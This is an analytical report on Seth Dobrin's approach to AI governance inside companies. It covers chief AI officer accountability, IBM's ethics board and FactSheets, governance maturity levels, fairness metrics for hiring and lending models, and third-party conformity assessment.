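# Seth Dobrin's framework for AI governance inside companies

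## What is Seth Dobrin's approach to AI governance, and where has he set it out?

Seth Dobrin, a geneticist by training, became IBM's first Global Chief AI Officer in 2021 and now runs ARYA Labs, an AI company. In interviews, IBM articles and a 2024 book, he has argued that a company's board and chief executive should name one person accountable for AI, and that a governing body with the power to stop projects should set the rules. Each project should start from the people who will use the system and the people it will affect, and staff should keep checking the model once it is in use. Dobrin also argues that a company run this way gets more value from AI, and gets it sooner. He has not set out the whole framework in a single document, so readers have to piece it together from statements he made for different employers and audiences.

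AI governance means the policies, assigned responsibilities and checks by which an organisation directs how it builds and uses AI. Heather Gentile, a product executive at IBM, defined it similarly to FutureCIO in August 2026, as directing, monitoring and managing an organisation's AI activities. Governance is supposed to serve the goal of responsible AI, which means building and using AI so that it does not wrong or harm the people it affects. A company can have extensive governance and still fall well short of that goal. For example, a lender might have strict sign-off rules for a model that turns down good borrowers because of where they live.

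An AI model is a program that has learned from data to predict, sort or generate something. The model lifecycle covers the stages from choosing the problem to building, testing, using and finally retiring the model. IBM calls its goal Trustworthy AI and breaks it into five aims: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. While at IBM, Dobrin told Hyperight, a Nordic data and AI outlet, that writing down principles is only one step, and that the five aims help IBM uphold them across the AI lifecycle.

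Dobrin intends governance inside companies to supplement the law. In the LRN podcast *What does responsible AI and machine learning look like for business leaders?*, recorded on 9 May 2023, he said that the internet and social media companies had promised to regulate themselves and "failed miserably". He wanted a public regulator for AI, modelled on the US agencies that oversee food, medicines and the environment. He described company policies as regulations that an organisation writes for itself, and said they matter even more while legislators are slow.

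### The posts he held

Dobrin worked on data and AI at Monsanto, the agriculture company, before he moved to IBM. He joined in November 2016 as vice president and chief data officer of IBM Analytics, according to QCRI's *Seth Dobrin, PhD* (2018), and was later chief data officer of IBM's Cloud and Cognitive Software business. He became Global Chief AI Officer in February 2021, according to Corinium's interview *Top 100 Data Innovator 2022* and Emerj's sponsored article *Getting Started with Enterprise AI Governance with IBM’s Chief AI Officer*, both from his time in the job.

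Dobrin left IBM in September 2022. On 9 November the Responsible AI Institute (2022), a non-profit that assesses and certifies AI systems, announced him as its president and a board member. The institute's main product is the conformity assessment, a check of whether a system or organisation meets a stated standard.

Sessionize's *Seth Dobrin*, a speaker profile, dates the launch of his advisory firm, Qantm AI, to 2022. DataIQ's *Seth Dobrin’s path to power* records that by 2023 he was also chief executive of Trustwise, which helps companies use generative AI safely. For a time he held the Trustwise, Qantm and institute posts together. He no longer runs Trustwise; BriefGlance's *Trustwise Taps Veteran Exec to Lead Charge in AI Trust Management* names Manoj Saxena as its chief executive. In July 2025 Dobrin and Łukasz Chmiel founded ARYA Labs as a public benefit corporation, a company whose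 charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. EnterpriseDB's *World Models and the AI-Ready Organization*, a podcast summary, still lists him as chief executive of both ARYA and Qantm.

For almost all the time he has spoken about governance, Dobrin has worked for organisations that sell related software, advice or assessments. This is normal in the field and doesn't make him wrong, but it is relevant whenever he recommends that companies buy or join something.

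### Human-centered AI

Dobrin starts from what he calls human-centered AI, which he explained most plainly to Corinium. Before anyone builds a system, the company asks who will use it, whom it will affect, what problem it solves, and how it would make someone's life "better, cheaper or faster". He says the answers make it much easier to see which biases to worry about, what kind of explanation responsible use requires, and how far to go in protecting the privacy of the data, the individuals and the model's endpoints (where other software sends requests to the model).

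The order matters because a list such as IBM's five aims doesn't show which aim should weigh most in a given project, or what "explainable" would mean there. Dobrin's questions are a way to find out. In Amazing Business Radio's *The Role of AI in Customer Care*, he told the customer-service writer Shep Hyken that organisations build AI to solve a problem and often think of the humans involved only at the end, a habit his questions also correct.

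His standard example is a model used in mortgage lending. The underwriter uses it to decide whether to lend, and it affects the applicant, who never sees it. He told LRN that a team has to keep both people in mind throughout development, especially when the system affects someone's health, wealth or livelihood.

The example can be extended beyond what Dobrin says. An underwriter needs an explanation she can check against the file, perhaps a list of the factors that moved the score. An applicant needs to know why the lender refused and what would change the answer. A team that thought only of its user would build the underwriter's explanation and call the model explainable, leaving the applicant without one. Such a team could also overlook the harm from bias, since errors that take up a few minutes of the underwriter's time may cause one group of applicants to lose their houses.

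Dobrin's view of facial recognition depends on its purpose. He described two systems to LRN that might share most of their technology. In one, a camera at an office door compares the face of someone badging in with the one record linked to that badge. In the other, cameras scan a crowd to pick people out. The person at the door has already identified herself and the system only confirms it, while the people in the crowd haven't agreed to anything. Dobrin treats mass surveillance as something a company may rule out altogether and one-to-one matching as a separate discussion. He said IBM had to have that discussion during the pandemic, when customers wanted to detect masks.

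The questions identify the underwriter and the applicant, but they don't settle what to do when a change helps one and disadvantages the other. The company also answers them on the applicant's behalf, and in these interviews Dobrin does not suggest asking applicants themselves. His "human-centered" approach also has an openly commercial aim. He told Hyken's listeners that the goal of AI is to drive business value through great customer care.

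Dobrin told Corinium that IBM had spent the previous twelve months turning a framework he had worked on "for the last decade or so" into a system. The result became part of what IBM calls Enterprise Design Thinking for Data and AI, which IBM linked to a wider method for drawing up an AI strategy. That method is meant to connect the human to the business strategy, the business strategy to the AI strategy, and the AI strategy to the daily work of the data teams. Ten years before 2022 is well before Dobrin joined IBM, so if his memory is right, he brought the core idea with him and IBM packaged it. The interview provides no earlier text for comparison, so the claim rests on his word.

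In that interview, Dobrin listed large language models among the things that would start to find production uses during 2022. His framework took shape around models that score, rank and forecast, and it addresses the concerns those models raise, such as bias, explainability and privacy. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, he told LRN that generative models were still just machine learning, repeating back how people behave on the internet, and he guessed that general AI was another fifty years off. Someone who holds that view will naturally look for danger in the data and the company's choices much more than in what a system might do on its own.

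### The order of work in the Emerj guide

The closest thing to a step-by-step version of Dobrin's approach is a guide that Emerj, an AI market research firm, based on a 25-minute interview with him. The interview took place in December, which must have been December 2021, the only December he spent in the post. IBM sponsored the article. Emerj wrote the guide's questions and the bracketed suggestions beneath them, and describes them all as "suggestions, not prescriptions". Dobrin's own words appear only in a few quotations. In one, he says he finds it "really hard" to tell anyone how to do AI governance and thinks the best way to learn is to do it.

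The company first decides what skills its governance leaders need, how it will find and train them, and what structure suits it. Emerj suggests a balance of business and technical experience, and points to IBM's AI ethics board, whose members come from several departments and review policies and proposed uses.

The company next sets its principles and policies, deciding what is out of bounds and asking how well it could defend itself after a mistake. For that defense, Emerj advises being able to show the process and what people did. It also suggests matching the policy to the use, so that a model that scores credit applications is monitored more closely for bias than one that recommends products. This fits well with Dobrin's human-centered questions, because the two models differ mainly in how they can affect people.

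Emerj inserts a "Step 2.5" between policies and technology, on persuading colleagues that governance will not simply put up roadblocks. It suggests opening the conversation with data governance, the rules for how a company collects and handles data, because people already see the need for it. This may be harder than it sounds, since Dobrin later told DataIQ that data maturity in most organisations was "disappointingly low" and that the attempt to adopt AI had made the problem worse.

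The next step is supporting technology. The company looks for general-purpose tools that can assess privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability and transparency, and Emerj advises fitting them around existing systems. Dobrin wants a tool that can assess these five aims "in context". A sponsor that sells such tools stands to gain most from this step.

The last step is monitoring, in which staff track each model's performance, robustness and fairness over time and check it for bias by age, gender, race, ethnicity and religion. Emerj then asks what other biases the company's own uses of AI might raise. A company that started from Dobrin's questions would ask that first. In a lending model, for example, the group at risk might be people with short credit histories, which none of those five categories covers.

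Emerj arranged the steps in the guide, but the order of the first half seems to be Dobrin's own. When LRN asked him in 2023 what a chief executive should do, he began with naming one accountable person, then moved to a governing body that sets policies and controls, and then to individual projects, including who uses them and whom they affect. He had left IBM by then and was not following headings supplied by someone else. His answer also explains why the guide starts from leadership while human-centered AI starts from the user, since leadership comes first for the company as a whole and people come first in each project. He did not discuss tools or monitoring, so the guide is weaker evidence of his views on the second half of the sequence.

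### The book

CRC Press published Dobrin's *AI iQ for a Human-Focused Future* on 18 July 2024, with a 2025 copyright date. According to the publisher, Dobrin argues that a company should start with its business strategy and fit AI to it, whereas much of the hype starts with the technology. He bases his advice on his own experience rather than case studies, stresses diversity in AI teams, and ends each chapter with takeaways and practical steps.

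*AI iQ for a Human-Focused Future* has thirteen chapters. It opens with "The Foundation" and "The Uncomfortable Truth About AI", then turns to tangible value, culture and organisational structure. The next five chapters cover readiness in infrastructure, data, AI, generative AI and compliance, and another explains how to assess it. Chapter 12 is titled "The Chief AI Officer, One Leader for AI", and the last chapter pulls the parts together. No chapter title contains the word "governance", but in a promotional endorsement Sid Ahmed Benraouane, who served on the US group for the ISO standard on managing AI, recommends the book as an argument for taking AI governance seriously. Another endorser, Nancy Ellis Morgan, a former chief data officer in the US intelligence community, singles out its use of repeated readiness assessments to plan the work and measure progress.

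The decision to leave out case studies makes the advice harder to check. Advice from experience can be very good, but to check it, a reader needs to know which company did what and what happened next.

### How much weight each source can bear

The LRN transcript is the best single source among the interviews for Dobrin's own views, because he speaks at length, in his own words, and after leaving IBM. He told LRN that he left partly because a senior executive always represents the company, whose views may not be his own. His statements from 2021 and 2022, including the Corinium and Hyperight interviews, show what IBM's chief AI officer was prepared to say in public, which may differ from what he thought. The LRN interview has its own slant, since he used it for what he called a "direct plug" for the institute.

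The Emerj article needs to be read with more care. One of its suggestions says that IBM has decided "not to participate in any facial recognition", but Dobrin told LRN more narrowly that IBM would not make general facial recognition tools that others could use for purposes it disapproved of. Only the narrower policy would allow facial recognition at an office door.

Dobrin's book is the best source for his approach, and his newsletter, Silicon Sands News, is less useful. The posts filed under *Responsible AI* in 2024 and 2025 deal mostly with investment, public policy and technology, and hardly at all with how a company should govern its models. A 2026 issue, *Worlds Over Words*, praises companies that build safety into a system's architecture and "not as a policy layer", and it lists ARYA Labs among the contenders. *ARYA* (2026), a technical paper that Dobrin co-wrote, makes a similar case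 for the company's own design. This is a shift of emphasis for Dobrin, who made his name on policies and accountable executives, and it matches what he now sells. In the EnterpriseDB podcast, though, he still attributes success to incentives, decision rights and support from leaders.

Company material and speaker biographies are useful for little beyond dates and job titles. BLLA's *Dr. Seth Dobrin*, a biography for a hotel investment conference, describes him as the world's first chief AI officer and a father of responsible AI. But Harvard Kennedy School's *Sol Rashidi* describes Rashidi, who became a chief AI officer in 2016, as the first, at least for large companies. Rashidi wrote the foreword to Dobrin's book.

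## Who inside a company should answer for its AI?

Dobrin wants the board of directors and the chief executive to appoint one executive who answers for the company's AI. He asked LRN's listeners who would be "wearing the orange jumpsuit" (an American prison uniform) "if something goes wrong", and who would have to explain the failure to a newspaper reporter. He thinks companies often leave this undecided, even when they are otherwise trying to govern AI well. He also wants each AI system to have someone below that executive who answers for it.

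In May 2023, Dobrin thought responsibility for AI was falling by default to companies' privacy staff. The International Association of Privacy Professionals had just announced an effort to train them in AI governance, and Dobrin, who sat on its governance board, welcomed it. Training helps, but privacy is only part of the problem, since a model can use data lawfully and still be unfair.

### The officer's duties

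Dobrin described the chief AI officer's job most fully in February 2024, before DeepFest, an AI conference in Riyadh. In One Giant Leap's *Why do Chief AI Officers matter?* (2024), he lists eight duties. Two concern strategy: making AI a source of growth and placing its leader at executive level. Three concern people: building a culture that is ready for AI, hiring and training staff, and managing change, which includes winning budgets and dealing with resistance. Two concern money, justifying what the company spends on AI and measuring what it gets back, and the remaining one is governance.

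In Dobrin's account, governance focuses on data usage, model transparency and algorithmic accountability. He doesn't define the terms, but a mortgage lender might apply them roughly as follows. Data usage covers whether the model may learn from an applicant's shopping history as well as her credit file. Transparency covers what the lender can tell the underwriter, the applicant and a regulator about how the model reaches a score. Accountability determines who has to notice when the model goes wrong and who has to fix it.

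Dobrin bases his case for executive rank on the size of the risk. At a conference in Austin in September 2023, he called the risk from AI "similar or greater" than the risk from cybersecurity and said directors often neglect it (Yao, *Making AI a Board-Level Priority, Applied Intelligence Live! Austin 2023*, 2023). He wants governance to start with the board and filter down through executives and middle managers to everyone else. He doesn't say in these interviews whom the officer should report to. It would probably be the chief executive, since the officer sits at executive level and is chosen by the board and chief executive, but this is an inference.

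### One person to promote AI and police it

Seven of the eight duties are about getting a company to use more AI or get more out of it. The eighth may require the same officer to stop a project. Suppose a lending model is expected to save a lot of money, but tests late in development show that it rejects too many people with short credit histories. A delay would reduce the return the officer has to report, while going ahead would harm applicants the officer will never meet.

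The conflict is sharper when the officer also controls the AI budget. IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value* reports that 61% of chief AI officers do, so many of them would be stopping something they had chosen to fund. Some job descriptions openly combine the roles. In *You just hired your first CAIO. Now what?* (Kell, 2025), Gowtham Gundu, who became chief AI officer of the shopping app Fetch in 2025, said his goals included setting AI governance for the whole company and working out how to bring its AI applications to market.

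Dobrin doesn't discuss this conflict in the DeepFest interview, but he had given LRN part of an answer nine months earlier, when he proposed a governing body with "significant teeth" alongside the accountable executive. He said that if a dispute over one of the body's decisions reaches the chief executive, she should defer to the body and "never override them". He compared overriding it to giving children one answer from their mother and another from their father.

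A body like that would keep the officer from having the final say, provided the officer doesn't run it. Dobrin doesn't say whether the officer would, or who should choose the members. His rule for the chief executive is also too broad. It makes sense that she shouldn't approve a project the body has refused, but it is hard to see why she shouldn't stop one it has wrongly approved.

Other departments can supply some of the missing independence. Lawyers can decide what the law forbids, and risk staff can rate the possible harm on a scale that the AI officer didn't write. Internal auditors can check later whether the officer followed the process. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends a senior committee that seats the chief AI officer, if there is one, beside the heads of security, compliance, privacy and audit. This only works if they can disagree with the AI officer without risking their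 jobs. The head of audit would also do better to attend without a vote, since someone who helped approve a system can't audit the approval independently.

Another safeguard is to give the officer direct access to the board. In Amrop's *Unlocking a New Chief, the CAIO*, Supheakmungkol Sarin, co-founder of AI Safety Asia, argues that the officer should report to the chief executive and also have a formal channel to a board committee. Sarin reasons that the same decisions carry both the large gains and the large risks, so the officer needs enough independence to pause an unsafe deployment. This protects a cautious officer from an impatient chief executive, but does little if the officer is impatient too.

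### How IBM reviews a proposed use

Dobrin's model for a body with the power to enforce its decisions is IBM's AI Ethics Board, which dates from 2019. The design is IBM's, not his. The board's co-chairs, Christina Montgomery, then the chief privacy and trust officer, and Francesca Rossi, the company's global leader for AI ethics, described its four parts in a 2023 article for IBM. A Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders oversees the board and helps set how much risk the company will accept. The board itself makes the central decisions. Each business unit has "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics who are the first to hear concerns. An advocacy network of volunteers promotes the principles within their own teams, and a project office connects these groups.

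Neither co-chair was the executive in charge of getting a return from AI, so by 2023, at least, IBM had separated the conflicting duties in Dobrin's list by making different people responsible for promoting AI and policing it.

Dobrin's best example shows how a case might move through this system. He told the Austin audience that during the pandemic IBM had a $10 million consulting project that included general-purpose facial recognition, which the company's policies ruled out. He didn't describe each stage of the review, so what follows applies IBM's published procedure to the facts he gave.

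The consulting unit's focal point would see the proposal first and start an assessment. According to IBM's 2024 report on the board's first five years, the assessment covers the data behind the technology, where it will be used and by whom, and whether someone could later use it for harm. A focal point can handle a low-risk case without the board. A tool that sorts invoices would probably stop there, but facial recognition would not. Reed explains in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* that a higher-risk case gets a formal risk assessment and goes to the board.

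According to Reed, the reviewers then consider the proposal's intended use, its likely users, the possible harm and any threat to individual rights. They check it against privacy law, industry rules and IBM's principles, including the five aims of Trustworthy AI. They also compare it with earlier decisions and with a list of uses that always need the board's approval. In the pandemic case, a system that could pick out any face in a crowd would fail on intended use before anyone measured its accuracy.

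The board can also approve a proposal with guardrails, which limit how the client may use the system. It seems to have done that here. Dobrin said IBM would accept one-to-one matching with full consent, and Yao's article quotes him as also accepting "mass detection". He almost certainly said "mask detection", the example he had given LRN, because IBM was refusing to do mass surveillance. Yao doesn't report whether the client took the narrower version.

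Dobrin praises the board for outcomes like this one. He told LRN that the board stopped projects and kept large contracts from ever reaching clients, and he told the Austin audience that IBM had begun to divest things that didn't fit its ethos. IBM's five-year report doesn't include the number of proposals the board reviewed, changed or refused. Dobrin's recollections are therefore better evidence of the board's power than IBM's account, although he is a former IBM executive describing the company's successes.

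Focal points assess projects in their own units, and one who is under pressure or misjudges a case can keep it from the board by rating it low-risk. IBM presents this sorting as a benefit because harmless projects move faster. It probably is, but someone outside the unit would need to recheck a sample of the cases that focal points cleared.

The other weak point is that IBM's own senior leaders make up the committee that oversees the board, although Dobrin said the directors had commissioned it. The members quoted in the five-year report all work for IBM, and one manages its data and AI software products. A board like this can stop a bad contract but is less well placed to challenge a strategy that the whole leadership has already adopted. IBM has since renamed the board the IBM Responsible Technology Board.

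### Gartner's case against the post

In March 2024, a month after the DeepFest interview, the research firm Gartner argued in *Don't Rush to Appoint a Chief AI Officer* (McCartney, 2024) that in most companies a head of AI below executive level can handle both parts of a chief AI officer's job. Those parts are coordinating many AI projects that need the same specialists and data, and multidisciplinary governance.

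Gartner reasons that decisions about AI are also business, social and ethical decisions, and that rules made within separate departments produce inconsistent standards. Someone has to lead and be accountable, but that doesn't necessarily justify adding another top executive. "Forget the job title, and focus on the value of AI", advises Frances Karamouzis, the analyst behind the research. Birju Shah, who led AI at Uber for three years and now teaches at the Kellogg School of Management, also said in Kellogg Insight (2025) that not every business needs a chief AI officer.

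Dobrin would probably agree with half of this, since his advice to fit AI to the business strategy is close to Gartner's complaint about technology plans "masquerading as a strategy". Judging by his other statements, he would probably object to the lower rank. If AI is as risky as cybersecurity, directors need to hear directly from the person responsible for it. That person also has to win budgets and overcome resistance, which is harder for someone less senior. He might add that a junior manager in that role would take the blame for decisions that more senior people had made.

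The last point is good, but the reply as a whole is weaker than it looks, because Dobrin's other proposal already supplies much of the authority. If the chief executive defers to the governing body, a head of AI two levels down can take a dangerous project to that body and expect its decision to hold. High rank would still help with budgets, recruitment and getting other executives' attention, but these belong mainly to the part of the job that involves promoting AI.

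IBM's experience also supports Gartner's position. None of the four parts of IBM's ethics review depends on a chief AI officer, and its 2026 article *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* acknowledges that the company no longer has one. The nearest equivalent is Joanne Wright, the senior vice president for transformation and operations. Wright is accountable for how AI changes the way IBM works but says "I don't 'own' AI", because each leader answers for adoption in their own team. Dobrin's former employer therefore divides a responsibility that he wants to concentrate. The article doesn't explain why the post lapsed, so its absence is not evidence that it failed.

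### Titles and reporting lines since 2025

Other companies have been appointing chief AI officers too, though it is hard to tell how fast. Kell cites an Amazon Web Services survey of 3,739 senior IT decision-makers, in which 60% said in 2025 that their organisation had one. IBM's figures, apparently from 2,000 organisations, are 26% for 2025 and 76% for 2026. The two figures for 2025 can't both describe companies in general. The surveys may have covered different kinds of company or counted different jobs, and both sponsors sell AI services.

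Organisation charts don't rely on what respondents say. The Official Board's *AI Takes the lead* compares the charts of 45,000 companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue in June 2024 and October 2025. Over those 16 months, the number of AI roles in the top two levels below the chief executive grew sixfold. The chief AI officer title was very rare at the start, though, so it could still be uncommon even after growth that fast.

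Companies that appoint an officer disagree about where to put the job. Andrew Chin of the asset manager AllianceBernstein, a former chief risk officer, told Kell that the post shouldn't report to a technology executive because the focus should be on outcomes, not tools. He reports to the chief operating officer. Ashok Srivastava of the software company Intuit reports to the chief technology officer, and the two plan its AI products together. Both arrangements suit the work, but neither was designed mainly around the power to stop a project. Kell spoke to a handful of executives, enough to show a range of arrangements but not which is most common or works best.

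Schellman, a firm that audits companies' controls, reports in *New Report* (2026) that 42% of the organisations surveyed gave decisions about buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer or head of IT. Only 16% gave them to a chief data or AI officer, and 10% to the chief executive. Schellman warns that the person who approved a purchase may also be liable when it goes wrong. Dobrin would presumably welcome this clear accountability, but it also gives that person a reason to play down an incident.

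The British standards body BSI (2026) announced research in August that comes closer to Gartner's position than to Dobrin's. BSI found several models in use, including chief AI officers, information or data chiefs with wider duties, governance councils and ownership by business units, but no single best one. It concludes that the title of the person or team responsible matters less than their authority, resources and reach across departments. The announcement gives no sample size, and BSI doesn't appear to have compared how often AI caused harm under each model, so its conclusion is closer to informed judgement than to a measured result. Many companies also lack the basic processes an officer would need. In the paper itself, BSI (2026) reports that 47% of organisations use formal processes to govern AI and only 30% have a process for assessing its risks.

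The closest official counterpart to Dobrin's approach is the Japan AI Safety Institute's nonbinding *Chief AI Officer Guidebook* (2026). It recommends an independent executive who reports directly to the chief executive and is responsible for both promoting and controlling AI. The officer would chair a company-wide committee that meets at least monthly to review new uses, and would report to the directors at least once a year. The institute also wants the officer to be able to veto or suspend the use of systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. However, appointing an officer doesn't shift legal responsibility, and the relevant business owner still makes the final business decision in each case.

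The institute does more than Dobrin to address the conflict between promoting AI and policing it. It sends likely high-risk cases to a separate risk or ethics committee, and it wants the company to keep records that can withstand an audit. But the committee only advises, and the chief executive decides on high-risk AI. An officer who wants to stop a harmful system has strong powers to do so. If the officer and the chief executive both want to go ahead, the committee can't stop them, whereas Dobrin's rule would require the chief executive to defer to the committee.

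## How should a company document and monitor its models?

A governing body can stop a harmful model only if someone tells it about the harm. The people who built the model may never have checked for harm, and the people it affects usually see only their own result. Dobrin's approach to this problem at IBM was to test each model against the five aims of Trustworthy AI, keep a standard record of it, and automate as much of the recording and checking as possible.

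Dobrin told Hyperight about a large North American retail chain that wasn't sure it could trust the models it used for advice on hiring. The chain wanted to know whether a model might be biased against one gender or age group without anyone realising, and how to keep the model within limits as the data changed. In *To Build Trust in AI, Focus on These Three Questions* (Gunnar, 2020), Ritika Gunnar, another IBM executive, describes how such a bias can arise. If a company has mostly hired men, being male is correlated with getting the job in its records, and a model trained on those records can become biased towards men.

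Dobrin said the chain now monitors its hiring for bias. He gave no figures for how biased the models were or how much IBM's help improved them.

### The five aims

Dobrin puts privacy first and calls it "the backbone of all AI governance". The retailer would have to check that its system protects applicants' information at every stage. Kelly Churchill, then Dobrin's chief of staff, extends this protection to whatever a company infers from the data (Churchill, in *Foundations of trustworthy AI*). A model's prediction that an applicant is pregnant would need protection too.

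A model is explainable if people can understand how it reached a decision and which factors counted. Gunnar thinks a rejected applicant deserves a better reason than "our model told us so", and that the company should be able to identify what would have changed the outcome. Transparency means sharing information about the model with the people who need it. A retailer could publish its model's entire design and still leave an applicant for a cashier job with no idea why she didn't get an interview.

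Dobrin defines a model as fair if the company has monitors and safeguards that limit bias. This definition covers precautions but not results. A model is robust if it can withstand threats that would make it less accurate or more biased, such as applicants who learn which keywords it rewards.

Dobrin told the technology outlet SiliconANGLE that nobody can trust an AI system without all five (*AI builds its future at the edge*, 2021). This standard is hard to meet, partly because the aims can conflict. The retailer has to know each applicant's gender to find out whether its model favours men, but a strict approach to privacy would discourage it from collecting that information. Dobrin doesn't explain in these interviews how to settle such a conflict.

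### FactSheets

A FactSheet is IBM's standard record of a model's purpose, data, tests, performance and permitted uses. IBM's researchers proposed FactSheets in 2018, and Dobrin (2020) announced in a post on 9 December that the company would build them into its commercial software during 2021.

The company first creates a template that lists what its teams must record. For the hiring model, that might include the years of data it learned from, the tests it passed, the laws that apply, and a rule that recruiters may use it for shop-floor jobs but not for promotions. Software then captures these facts as the team builds, updates and runs the model, and produces reports in different formats for different readers. IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI*, a companion article to Churchill's, suggests risk managers, regulators and the general public as readers.

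The case for automation is that people document models badly. Dobrin imagined a telecoms company whose records for regulators were manual, improvised and incomplete. In a survey that IBM commissioned, 68% of AI professionals at larger companies thought their teams spent a medium or large amount of time on documentation.

Dobrin compared FactSheets to the nutrition labels on food. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because regulators usually decide what a food label must list, while a company writes its own FactSheet template. If a retailer's template leaves out age, the software will leave it out of every report. Dobrin and Montgomery also wrote in 2021 that FactSheets make AI more explainable. FactSheets certainly make AI more transparent, but a list of a model's components doesn't explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

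### From level 0 to level 5

IBM's maturity model describes how far a company has developed its governance of the model lifecycle. Dobrin summarised it for Hyperight, and IBM has published a fuller version. To illustrate how the levels differ, we can use invented figures for the retailer's hiring model. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the model passes 300 men and 210 women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. The retailer has chosen 0.80 as its alert line, so at least 240 women would have to pass to reach it if the men's rate stayed the same.

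At level 0, each team uses its own tools and the company has no central policies. This is flexible, but the company can't work out where its risks lie. The hiring team might measure only how well its model predicts recruiters' past choices, and a model that favors men would do well on that test if the recruiters had favored men too. Probably nobody would compare the selection rates for men and women. A rejected woman couldn't compare them, because she would know only her own result.

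Level 1 adds written policies and, in IBM's version, an agreed list of the information a team must supply before anyone validates its model. The company doesn't enforce either. If a policy says to avoid gender bias, the hiring team might delete the gender column and consider the job done, even though the model still infers gender from career breaks. A careful colleague might notice, but IBM still considers the risk high at this level because teams can misunderstand a policy or occasionally subvert it.

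At level 2, the company adopts common metrics and a monitoring tool, so someone finally sees the 0.70. That person would usually belong to a central validation team, which can ask the hiring team to explain the gap. The validation team may not find the cause, and it will miss whatever the metrics leave out. If the tool compares men with women but not older applicants with younger ones, it covers only half of what the retailer asked about.

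Level 3 brings the company's data and models into one catalogue, which also records each model's lineage, meaning the data, code and earlier versions it came from. The validators might now discover that the ratio was 0.86 until the team added hiring records from a chain the retailer had bought. The chief risk officer could also look for other models trained on the same records. But people still enter much of this information by hand, and a busy data scientist may forget to log an important change.

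At level 4, software captures the information automatically, so new records enter the log even if no one remembers to add them. IBM's claim that this removes any risk of leaving out metrics or versions is too strong. If a third of applicants don't state their gender, for example, the software will calculate a precise ratio that covers only the other two thirds. The validation team gets better evidence sooner, but someone still has to act on it.

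Level 5 adds automatic enforcement. The system blocks the hiring model because its score of 0.70 is below the threshold, which leaves staff free to concentrate on the riskiest cases. A bad rule is still a danger because it now applies everywhere, and a model that scores 0.81 may go into use without anyone looking at it. The retailer also has to decide who sorts the applications while the model is blocked, since its recruiters may be no fairer than the model.

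The scale measures how reliably a company applies its policies, regardless of how good those policies are. A level 5 retailer that doesn't check for age bias could treat older applicants worse than a level 2 retailer that does. Neither Dobrin nor IBM offers evidence that companies do less harm as they reach higher levels.

### What the ratio cannot decide

Dobrin suggested his own blocking rule in a 2023 interview for *Artificial Intelligence is not magic* (Oprea), saying that a lender might require women to make up between 45% and 55% of the people who get mortgages. If the balance falls outside that range, the model can't go into production, and the team adjusts the model's settings until it performs well with less unwanted bias. His rule measures the make-up of the successful group, whereas the retailer's ratio compares each group's chance of success. The two measures can disagree, as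 a second set of invented figures shows.

| Applicants | Selected | Ratio of selection rates | Women's share of those selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 300 men, 210 women | 0.70 | 41% |
| 1,500 men, 500 women | 450 men, 150 women | 1.00 | 25% |

The first model fails both tests. The second gives men and women the same chance but fails Dobrin's test because fewer women applied. Whether that should count against the model depends on what the retailer thinks it owes to women who never applied, which software can't determine. More generally, Christopher Penn, whose firm was an IBM partner, writes in *Building Trusted AI Systems* (Penn, 2021) that a company's ethics and values determine which approach to fairness it takes. Dobrin also told Oprea that people should try to eliminate only the biases relevant to the decision, not every bias.

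The retailer also can't tell from a ratio of 0.70 why the gap exists. Perhaps the model scores people higher if they can work late evenings, and more of the men can. Someone who knows the shops has to judge whether the job requires late work. The retailer could also clear the alert by cutting the men's rate to 26%, which would raise the ratio to 0.81 without helping any women. In a small branch where three of ten men and two of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman passing would raise it to 1.00.

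### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes before launch may fail later. Dobrin and Montgomery explained IBM's approach in *How a human-centered approach is building trustworthy AI* (2021), an episode of Smart Talks with IBM, a podcast IBM paid for. They argued for continuous monitoring on the grounds that a machine-learning model keeps adjusting itself, while finished software doesn't change. This is overstated, because many models stay fixed until someone retrains them. The advice is still right, since the applicants change even when the model doesn't. A recruitment drive that attracts more people returning from career breaks could suddenly push a good ratio below the threshold.

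Monitoring performance may not catch this. In Tech Wire Asia's *Done right, human ethics can ensure AI bias is curbed*, Dobrin gives the example of Regions Bank, where alerts kept staff continuously informed of their models' accuracy. A hiring model can predict past decisions accurately and still be unfair. Its real accuracy is also hard to measure, because the retailer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The retailer therefore needs separate checks for bias. Mangla, Marchi and colleagues (2021), in *AI Governance*, recommend running these as systematically as developers check for bugs and recording the results in a FactSheet.

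### Bringing in an outsider

In the steps described so far, the company that wants to use the model does all the checking. At the Responsible AI Institute, Dobrin promoted an outside check based on conformity assessments. He acknowledged in AI Business' *Former IBM AI Chief on New Nonprofit Role, Responsible AI Outlook* that few organisations were ready for a certification audit. The institute therefore let them use the same assessment to check their own work or have a second party check it.

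The institute's Var Shankar matched these options to risk in *Presentation to Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Shankar, 2023). Low-risk systems get a self-assessment, and medium-risk systems get a workshop and second-party review. High-risk systems get an audit by an accredited independent body, and the audit can lead to certification. The hiring model affects people's livelihoods, so it would presumably require an audit. But it wouldn't require one if the retailer rated it low-risk, and IBM's ethics review has the same weakness.

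According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* (2023), the assessment has between 89 and 100 questions, each scored from 0 to 5, on subjects including bias, explainability and robustness. The certificate covers one use of AI rather than the whole company, so a certificate for the retailer's hiring model wouldn't cover its pricing model. In the first pilot, the accounting firm EY assessed automated lending at ATB Financial, a Canadian bank, under the supervision of Canada's national standards body.

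Dobrin compared the arrangement to SOC 2, a type of audit in which an independent accountant reports on how a service company protects its customers' data. The comparison works well for suppliers. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, the institute's director of partnerships, told Cybersecurity Law Report that suppliers wanted something similar to reassure buyers without handing over a lot of private information. But fairness depends more on the customer than data protection does. Encryption works in much the same way for every customer, while a hiring model that treats one retailer's applicants fairly may treat a different group unfairly.

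The institute's independence was also limited, because its members funded it and some membership packages included the assessment workshop, although a separate accredited firm would carry out the formal audit. Dobrin said in RTInsights' *6Q4* (2022) that the institute was the only independent non-profit in its field "approved to certify against published standards". But the following spring, Cybersecurity Law Report wrote that the Canadian body would probably approve the assessment programme by summer.

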